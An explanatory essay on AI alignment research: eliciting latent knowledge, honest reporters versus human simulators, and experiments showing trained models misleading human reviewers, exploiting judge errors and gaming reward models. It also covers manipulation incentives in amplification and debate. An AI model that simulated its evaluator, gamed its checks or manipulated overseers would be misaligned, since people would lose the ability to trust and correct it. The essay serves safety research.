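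A model needs little extra machinery to predict people if it already does so for its main task. A trading system has to predict executives and investors, so it contains most of what it needs to predict a labeller. The instrumental policy only has to look up one of those predictions, while the intended policy needs rules for turning the model's internal results into ordinary language. For illustration, Christiano supposes that the lookup takes 1,000 bits to specify and the rules take 10,000. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a policy, the honest policy starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than the instrumental one.

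These numbers may overstate the gap. Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, notes in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) that a model of people must already contain a lot of information about language, which an honest policy could reuse. Reusing it is harder if the model represents people as collections of neurons, because word meanings are then difficult to extract.

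Honest answers take less work to produce than predictions of human answers when a system has no other reason to model people. To predict a human labeller's answers, a system that models only a vault's locks and motors would have to build a model of her from scratch and reproduce her reasoning for every question. A direct translator could instead use what the predictor has already worked out. This advantage depends on the translation being short, which it may not be if the predictor is large or describes the vault in unfamiliar terms.

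### Making honest answers pay for themselves

In 2021 Christiano proposed a three-step method for removing the instrumental policy's advantage. It uses a network with one model of the world and two outputs, or heads. One head is supposed to answer honestly and the other to predict what a person would say. The designers also need a small set of questions that they are confident both heads should answer the same way.

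In an idealized version of the first step, the learning process fills in the network in two stages. It first draws both heads at random, along with the half of the world model that contains nothing about how people answer questions. It then repeatedly draws the other half, which includes the model of people, until the two heads agree on the small set.

The saving comes from the second stage. A description of people normally has to include how they use words. But the honest head already specifies what words mean, so requiring agreement rules out nearly every description of people who use words differently. If one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions passes, the requirement supplies 10,000 bits that the learner would otherwise have to specify. If the world model takes N bits, the total is

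(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

The 11,000 bits specify the two heads. Honest answering constrains the possible people, which saves as many bits as it takes to specify, but this only brings the total down to the number of bits needed for the instrumental policy alone.

To break the tie, the designers add a more careful labelling process using extra recordings, several witnesses and AI assistants. This process is meant to catch some of the ordinary labeller's mistakes, and the first head has to match the corrected labels on a larger set of questions. The two heads still only have to agree on the small set. Christiano supposes that predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits, because the process involves AI systems as large as the model itself.

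| First head | Second head | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | Predicts the ordinary labeller | N + 1,000 |
| Answers honestly | Predicts the careful process | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the careful process | Answers honestly | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the careful process | Predicts the careful process | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the careful process | Predicts the ordinary labeller | Over N + 1,000, if agreement saves under 1,000 bits |
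| Predicts the ordinary labeller | Anything | Doesn't fit the corrected labels |

The cheapest combination that fits has an honest first head, which is the one the designers would use.

The third step concerns mistakes that even the careful process misses. Suppose a chair is hidden behind a table and every labeller overlooks it. The resulting label pushes the model away from honesty only if the model knows about the chair and understands why people missed it. Christiano therefore suggests giving feedback only when people are confident that one of two answers is better, and asking the model to help explain possible mistakes.

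He admitted that these assumptions were rather heroic and thought the details were unlikely to hold up. The proposal's main contribution is to show that how hard it is to train a model to be honest depends on how designers set up training, not just on how complicated honesty is.

### Hubinger's objections

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* examines the first step by looking for networks that meet the same requirement and take fewer bits to specify, but aren't honest. These are easy to find because a designer who rewards a network for meeting one requirement can't easily stop it from meeting a more useful one. For example, a network could use the second head to require that its world model be logically consistent. That would save bits on the world model while the first head kept predicting human answers.

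| Problem | Why the saving may disappear | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-splitting | It may take many bits to specify which parts of the network belong to which stage | Let both parts grow, with a penalty proportional to their size |
| Composition | Another requirement, such as consistency, may already supply the same facts about language | Impose several requirements in sequence |
| Dataset conditioning | A network can require its world model to predict one part of each training input from another, which supplies much of the world model | Check agreement on all possible inputs |
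| Understandability checking | Checking all inputs requires a rule for which questions a person should understand, and that rule costs bits | Find a simple rule |
| Event avoidance | A network can describe people who never do anything complicated, which makes agreement easier | Hold the honest head fixed while training for agreement |
| "Rocks for brains" | A network can describe people who understand nothing, so the rule exempts every question | Define a set of basic factual questions without using a human model |

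Hubinger considers the original version of dataset conditioning nearly fatally flawed because its agreement check reveals the training data. Checking agreement on all inputs fixes this but creates the most serious difficulty, which he also considers nearly fatal. The network then has to exempt questions that people can't understand, and it can exempt every question by describing people who understand nothing.

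A different objection, from a reader, was that many questions have no single honest answer. If someone asks how to design a chair, thousands of true statements are relevant, and choosing among them requires some idea of what the person wants. Christiano replied that debaters could argue over which answer is best and use the honest head to settle closed factual questions. The reader answered that this moves the problem to the judge, who may also predict human verdicts instead of judging honestly. The reader is right about questions of value, but in the vault example the designers only need an honest answer to the closed question of whether the diamond is there.

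### Penalties on complexity and time

A simpler approach penalizes features that a human simulator has and a direct translator lacks. To test this idea, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the labeller each represent the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables connected by probabilities.

A penalty on complexity should favor a translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain the labeller's whole network, while the translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's network. The counterexample is a very large predictor that represents the vault in terms of fields. The translator then has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from molecules to solid objects before it can identify a diamond. Each step makes the translator larger, but the labeller's network stays the same size, so the simulator eventually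 becomes simpler.

A translator can take less computation time than a simulator because it can reuse work the predictor has already done, while a simulator has to reproduce the labeller's reasoning for each question. But a translator may have to read much more as the predictor grows. Suppose simulating the labeller takes ten million operations, and a translator performs one operation for every thousand variables in the predictor. With a hundred million variables, translation takes 100,000 operations, a hundredth as many as simulation. With ten trillion variables, it takes ten billion operations, a thousand times as many as simulation.

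This counterexample works only if the labeller's reasoning is fairly easy to reproduce. Some inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are extremely hard, but they may be too hard for the translator as well. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether designers could find training questions that are hard for a simulator but easy for a translator. They consider time penalties more promising than the labelling strategies or a complexity penalty.

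*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing a reporter for relying on the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. An honest reporter can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. But suppose a thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, the labeller is certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor hasn't yet worked out whether the thief will take it. A reporter that predicts the labeller's belief can therefore say the diamond is safe before an honest reporter can say it is gone.

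Another penalty targets inconsistency. If two runs of the vault are almost identical and the tampering is obvious in only one, a simulator reports tampering only in that one. People could notice this mismatch and penalize it. But a reporter could instead learn to give answers that pass any consistency check a person can apply, and with a large enough predictor this might take less work than translating. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as "very far from watertight".

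One group of proposals in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* tries to detect the simulator directly. Designers might use a second model to predict people's behavior from the reporter's internal activity, and penalize the reporter if the predictions were accurate. But an honest reporter is also useful for predicting people, since its answers match theirs whenever people are right. The penalty would therefore have to depend on how the reporter reaches its answers, not just on whether they help with the prediction.

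### When people and machines use different concepts

All of these methods are harder to apply if the predictor has no variable for "diamond". It might record what is at each point in space, in which case a translator can check which points contain diamond and whether they are inside the vault. But it might also use concepts that match nothing in human thought. ARC calls the problem of finding the right translation "ontology identification". *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists arbitrarily severe concept mismatches as one of the features that make this problem especially hard.

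Christiano writes the two policies in a form that shows where the difficulty lies. Let q be the question and ω the footage. Let s be a state of the world in the labeller's concepts and s′ a state in the machine's:

Human answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

Intended answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

P(s | ω) is what the labeller would infer from the footage, and P′(s′ | ω) is what the machine infers. The function c translates the machine's states into hers. Predicting the human answer doesn't require c, because the machine can get from its own concepts to the labeller's through the footage, which it describes in the same way she does. If c is complicated enough, predicting her answer is easier than translating, even if the machine has no other use for a model of people. Christiano doubted that his 2021 proposal would work in this case.

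Christiano also considered using the fact that good translations tend to be smooth, meaning that they give similar answers for similar states of the machine. The machine represents a perfect picture of the diamond in front of the lens much like a slightly crooked one, and very differently from a safe diamond. A direct translator gives similar answers for the two pictures, while a simulator of human answers treats the perfect picture like the safe diamond. Penalizing large changes in answers between similar states would favor honesty, but someone would have to define which states are similar, and he could not find a way to do so.

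Even a perfect translation leaves out anything the labeller has no concept for. If the machine's plan involves tiny devices she can't imagine, an honest answer in her terms won't mention them. Christiano came to think this is probably tolerable, because such devices matter only if they eventually affect something she does understand, such as whether people remain in control. The machine could report that effect without explaining the devices.

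Imitative generalization, a variant of the approach to better labels, has the same difficulty. It searches for the changes to a person's beliefs that would let her make the best predictions, and she then labels the data using those beliefs. But the beliefs that predict best might not include the concept of a diamond, in which case she couldn't answer the question.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

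*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to state the problem. These are graphs whose arrows show what influences what, with separate kinds of node for facts, decisions and rewards. In the vault example, the location of the diamond influences the footage, which the reporter and the evaluator both see. No arrow runs directly from the location to the reward, because the evaluator can't see the location. The location is therefore latent for her.

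An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it reports the value that the agent considers most likely. More precisely, the answer Y = y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

Prₐ(Y = y | e) ≥ Prₐ(Y = ŷ | e),

where e is what the agent observes and Prₐ is its own model of the world. The definition covers single best guesses, which can mislead. Suppose the agent gives a 40% chance that the diamond is in the vault, 35% that it is in the thief's bag and 25% that it is in the street. Its honest answer to "Where is the diamond?" is "in the vault", although it thinks the diamond is probably not there. If the question is "Is it in the vault?", the honest answer is "no".

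The positive result is that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a capable enough agent whose observations determine the answer, so rewarding true answers amounts to rewarding honest ones. Correct feedback also makes honesty the best policy on the questions it covers when the agent is sometimes wrong. For example, a football referee who has to rely on linesmen will make some mistakes, but if a perfect video review rewards him for each correct call, he does best by always reporting what he considers most likely.

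Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. They call an agent robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its reward under every change to the environment they consider. The theorem holds for almost all environments with one decision and one reward, provided that the best decision depends on the state of the world and that the decision affects only the reward.

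The impossibility theorem covers the case in which training contains no mistakes. It has five conditions:

1. Training covers only some of the possible distributions of situations.
2. The reward matches the evaluator's best guess about the answer.
3. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
4. She does make mistakes in some situations outside training.
5. The training method is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

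Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title because of the word "may". It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but an honest agent remains possible, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest one is. The proof is fairly direct once the conditions are in place. If two policies earn the same reward everywhere in training and the method doesn't favor either, it can select the wrong one.

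The fifth condition is the natural one to challenge, because real training isn't indifferent and finds some networks much more easily than others. Penalties on complexity or time are attempts to use that tendency. The theorem doesn't rule them out, though the 2021 counterexamples suggest that the tendency could also favor the simulator. Friedl and colleagues say they offer no solution, but they suggest that future work use interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, to give feedback on honesty. Training would then reward something other than the agent's behavior.

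They also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the mismatch of concepts.

### What trained models have learned so far

The theory predicts that a model will copy a labeller's systematic errors more readily than her random ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a related idea by training small language models on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. The test measured the share of probability each model gave to the correct solution, which would be 50% if the model only reproduced the frequencies in its data. When the errors were random, the share was 59% for the largest models, which had 86 million parameters. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, it was between 43.5% and 48.8% across model sizes, so the models did not favour correct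 solutions. On the main dataset, smaller models did not favour them even when the errors were random.

Larger models can also confuse what is true with what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples in which the two coincide, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, which is false and sounds false. It then tested them on claims where the two differ, such as the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, which is true but sounds false. During training, the models switched back and forth between generalizing by truth and by what sounds true, and further training did not steadily favor truth. This is close to the choice between the intended and instrumental policies, although "sounds true" is a much cruder rule than a simulation of a particular labeller.

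Other experiments avoid human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a task on which models do much better than people. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on 100 test questions. A method that used no human labels reached 80%, as high as training on correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did worse, because those labels were a poor way to elicit knowledge the model already contained.

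The method depends on the right concept being prominent in the model. It failed on a task in which the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun, because the model's idea of good poetry has nothing to do with the sun. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some contained a feature more prominent than truth, some had unbalanced training data, and some included questions to which the model could give no well-defined answer. None of the methods they tried did reliably well on any of these tests, including methods that train on easy questions to get honest answers to hard ones. In the vault, "what a person would believe" could be more prominent than the truth.

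Experiments with model judges show how policies adapt to an evaluator's errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a judge's errors generalize only when it consistently rejects a certain kind of correct answer. The trained model then doesn't give answers of that kind even when it could, and using a panel of judges that make the same error doesn't fix this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a policy that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English. It also reports that judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

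A policy can also learn what a judge wrongly accepts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy rose and then collapsed because the policy learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that it must be correct. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and collapse with learned reward models. Including correct answers for 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared rewards based on correct answers with rewards from a judge. A model with 1.5 billion parameters became about five percentage points more accurate when rewarded using correct answers, but showed no gain when rewarded by the judge. A smaller model showed no clear gain with either.

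These policies are instrumental in Christiano's broad sense, because they do whatever scores well. They don't show that a network simulates its judge, since a model can learn that assurances score well without predicting anyone's beliefs. It is encouraging that a few correct answers help, but in the vault example nobody has correct answers for the cases that matter.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to draw out a model's hidden knowledge by giving it a second, honest persona. The researchers tested this on an Anthropic model that had learned to exploit fictional biases in its reward system. The honest persona identified this behavior with 96% accuracy, and it often listed the biases when the researchers only asked it to talk about itself. Some of this accuracy may come from shortcuts, because another model had written the persona's training data. People had also planted the hidden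 facts and could easily understand them, unlike the facts behind an attack that depends on unknown physics.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a model on human evaluations of varying quality, each labeled with its quality, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. The labels encourage the model to learn how answers change as oversight improves. But the model could respond by predicting what an imaginary evaluator only somewhat better than those in training would accept, and that evaluator might still believe the camera.

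## Running the schemes with less knowledge of humans

A model without knowledge of people couldn't follow the instrumental policy by predicting its labeller. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for more work on AI designs that avoid such knowledge. They count amplification and debate among the methods that build in human modeling, but say some of the technical results might carry over if the feedback came from a purely algorithmic system independent of people.

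### The independent audit

Suppose a company wants a very capable AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The company isn't sure the AI is safe, so it first runs the AI in isolation on invented cities, then on stranger ones. Every design looks sensible and comes with supporting arguments and measurements. The company now has to decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant think this should depend partly on the system's knowledge of people. The company's reviewers can only check whether a design looks good to them, because they have no separate measure of how well it would serve the city. A system with information about transit but not about reviewers has little ability to make a bad design look good, so a design that looks good probably is good. If the system also has information about what reviewers notice and overlook, it can optimize directly for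 their approval. The reviewers should then expect to be fooled if bad designs that look good are easier to produce than good designs.

For example, suppose half of each system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad designs from the system that knows only about transit, 90% of its approved designs are good. If the other system's knowledge of the reviewers leads them to approve 60% of its bad designs, only 60% of its approved designs are good.

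Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying for an exam. A high score is good evidence that a student knows the subject if he studied the subject itself, but weaker evidence if he studied past exams instead.

Avoiding human models doesn't completely remove the problem. If engineers revise the system each time reviewers reject a bad design, this process can also select a design that fools people. With a 10% chance of approving each bad design, the reviewers have about a 52% chance of approving at least one of seven. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, because it acts only when engineers revise the system.

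Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model on a reward close to human approval affects people's ability to check its work. Their models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | People's error rate, before and after | Rise in approval of wrong answers, in points |
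|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of human ratings for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Reading, model of general human preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 |

The answers became barely more correct, if at all. On the reading task, the models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for.

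These results support the claim that optimizing for approval weakens an audit. They don't isolate the effect of knowing about people, because the models had learned from human text before the experiment. People with more time might also have caught more mistakes.

### Bugs, threats and simulated people

Kumar and Garrabrant give more reasons for caution. A bug could do more harm in a system that represents human values. If a programming error reversed the sign of its objective, a system built to solve puzzles would merely avoid solving them, while one built to satisfy people might try to do the opposite. A system that cares about human values also gives other actors something to threaten. And a good model of human psychology would help a system manipulate people or hide what it was doing.

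Kumar and Garrabrant's last two reasons concern what a detailed human model might contain. It might contain a being that feels pain, and mistreating that being would be morally wrong. Or, since people pursue goals, a program that predicts them might contain a part that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling makes this second problem only slightly more likely.

Rohin Shah accepted the point about manipulation but found most of the others unconvincing. He argued that the sign error matters only if engineers install a fixed description of human values that nobody can correct later. He also thought the audit argument was weaker than it looks, because a system needs some information about people's preferences to satisfy them reliably. He believed independent audits would help, but much less than a training method that works.

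### The task and the overseer

Shah's main reply was that a system's knowledge of people depends mostly on its task, and much less on who gives the feedback. If designers use amplification to train a system to make better transistors, it will mainly learn about transistors, even with a person in the loop. A system that writes advertisements has to learn about people whatever the training method.

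Garrabrant answered that in amplification and debate, people also oversee how a system reasons. Feedback on results might contain little information about people, but feedback on reasoning reflects how they think. Shah accepted this, and guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add perhaps 1% in a marketing system. He said he had made up the numbers.

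He still considered the oversight worth having, because without it a system could reach good results through reasoning that nobody understands. He also thought that a system somewhat smarter than people probably couldn't deceive them if it knew nothing about them, but that a far more capable one that wanted resources would have a reason to learn about people and might do so quickly. A system trained under good oversight might have learned to do what its users want by the time it became that capable.

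By 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed: he now thought they made a system harder to inspect. Engineers might one day be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing honest thought about people from thought about how to manipulate them. If a system should never think about people, inspectors only need to check whether it is doing so.

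Garrabrant and Shah disagreed more about where to put effort than about the facts. Neither thought it likely that a system without human models could do enough useful science to matter. Shah cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence that such systems can solve some problems, but he expected general scientific reasoning to be much easier to learn from people. Garrabrant wanted more research on systems without human models because no existing plan satisfied him. Shah preferred to improve oversight, which he thought far more likely to succeed.

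Garrabrant nevertheless ranked amplification among the best plans available. He suggested that for physics problems it should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the people, since it needs only a way to break problems into parts from them. If so, much of what amplification takes from people isn't specifically human.

### Influencing the human to reach a fixed point

Training can give the assistant a reason to influence the official as well as predict her. Garrabrant explained how with the equation X = Amplify^H(X), which holds when the assistant alone gives the same answers as the official does with its help. X appears on both sides, so training can close a gap between them in two ways. It can change the left-hand X until its answer matches the one the official gives with help, or it can change the right-hand X, whose replies the official reads, until she gives the answer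 that X already gives.

Suppose X rates the soundness of the dam report at 0.9 and tells the official that the gap in the rainfall records has a severity of 0.8. She subtracts the severity from 1 and rates the report at 0.2. A program then adjusts both of X's numbers to reduce the squared difference between the two ratings. It lowers X's numbers equally, because each has the same effect on the difference, and stops when X rates the report at 0.55 and gives the severity as 0.45. X and the official now agree, but only because X has understated the severity of the gap.

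If the program instead treats the official's 0.2 as a fixed target, it lowers X's rating to 0.2 and leaves the severity at 0.8. The example leaves out X's separate training on the severity question, which would push the severity back up. But that correction could fail if the official's answer to the severity question also depends on misleading replies from X.

Iterated amplification treats the team's answers as fixed targets, so X gains nothing within a round by changing what the official says. Garrabrant suspected that some of this incentive might return over many rounds in a much weaker form, since X's replies affect the answers that later versions copy, but he was unsure how to analyze this. He also described a way to rule out competing fixed points in HCH by giving each question a budget and each subquestion a smaller one. When the budget runs out, the person has to answer alone, so the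 answers at the bottom of the tree determine all the others.

Even with fixed targets, X has to predict the official across many questions, and Garrabrant considers this very close to manipulating her. Shah agreed that prediction and manipulation require many of the same skills, but doubted that an incentive matters much in practice if training never acts on it.

The protection also disappears if X learns from ratings. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the amplified team and training X to maximize it. Training would then reward any answer that persuaded the team to rate it more highly.

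Debate has this incentive from the start, because a debater's reward depends on the verdict. Debate relies on the opponent as a safeguard, rather than on a fixed target. Garrabrant thought manipulation was much more central to debate than to amplification. Shah found the arguments that debate encourages manipulation neither obviously right nor obviously wrong.

### Algorithmic judges

If a program supplies the feedback, the system has no person to influence. In the 2018 amplification experiments, for example, a hand-written algorithm chose the subquestions, and X had no way to manipulate it. Shah asked whether anything would change if a person gave identical feedback. Garrabrant said that in practice nothing would, because the tasks were simple and contained no information about how people work. This supports Shah's view that the task matters more than the source of feedback, at least for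 problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph.

Later projects have removed people from more of the training. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes several methods in which one part of a system, the challenger, sets problems and another part, the solver, tries to solve them. These methods were inspired by AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks, some involving several applications. A program calculates the reward by checking the state of the software against a reference, and people write none of the training tasks, demonstrations or reward labels.

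These methods remove people from only one stage of training. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text, so "data-free" describes only the training that follows. Its experiments also took rewards from preference models. Where no program can check the answer, the designers again rely on a learned judge, and the quality of its judgment limits how good the trained system can become.

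An algorithmic judge can also share the weaknesses of the people who will check the results. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the training reward depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The team chose this rule after finding that people wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. No person gave a reward during training, yet the models learned to write faulty programs that people approved. A difference between the judge's flaws and the auditor's protects an audit, but replacing a human judge with a program doesn't guarantee that difference.

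The transit design is harder still. Christiano and colleagues cite it as an example of a task with neither an algorithmic nor a human training signal. A program could calculate average travel times, but someone has to decide how much a shorter trip matters compared with noise or wheelchair access. The system may sacrifice anything the designers leave out of the objective, but an objective that includes everything they care about describes their values in detail. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this point and add that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who wrote them.

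### Hiding people from the learner

Another approach keeps the human judge but hides information about her from the system. Christiano considered this in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), hoping that a model that couldn't easily predict its labeller might answer honestly instead.

A model with no information about people would have no existing human model to reuse. But Christiano thought some information would inevitably leak. A model that observes tools or buildings can learn something about how their makers think and which concepts they find natural. He was uncomfortable with even moderate leakage, because the instrumental policy might be able to use that knowledge when the intended policy could not.

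The training answers also leak information about humans, because they show how the official understands the world. As in the vault example, a model could use the evidence they both see to map its own concepts to hers, even if it started with no information about her.

Christiano worried more broadly about "security through obscurity", where safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable learner. He preferred methods that work even if the learner understands people and its own training. He would reconsider hiding information only if other approaches failed.

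A comment on the post examines a way to remove information about people from a model during training. An adversary, usually a second model, tries to extract this information from the first model's internal activity, and training changes the first model until the adversary fails. If the adversary already has the information or can learn it by itself, its correct answers aren't evidence that the first model contains it. If the designers limit the adversary's time or computing power to prevent such learning, the first model may be able to encode the information in a form the adversary can't read.

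Language models can also infer facts that their training data never states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between Paris, labeled only "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. The model could then identify the city, name its country and answer questions about its food. Such inference was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex patterns, and this example relied on geography the model already knew. A language model also starts with a great deal of knowledge about people, so it has more to build on than a learner that starts with none.

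Developers can try to filter that knowledge out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removes material related to biological threats, using a list of blocked terms and then a classifier for suspicious documents. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that models can learn from short passages within otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that removes whole documents must discard a lot of useful text to catch every such passage.

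*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. The training repeatedly pushed the model away from predicting medical text while it learned normally from the remaining data. Restoring the missing knowledge in a model with a billion parameters then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

Developers can remove medicine and biological threats from their data and keep most of it, because those subjects are limited. But almost everything people write contains knowledge of people. Even a table of rainfall records shows what its authors thought worth measuring, and the dam report shows which arguments engineers expect officials to accept. Removing all such traces would leave almost no human text. A system trained in a computer-generated world instead would have to learn to reason without human examples, which Shah expects to be very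 difficult.

The assistant would also have to learn enough language to work with the official. It can't answer her subquestions without knowing what she means by "sound" or "safe", which is already some knowledge of people. Designers can more easily withhold the details of the audit. Wen and colleagues used programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and the full set of tests exposed faulty programs that had satisfied the training reward and passed human review.
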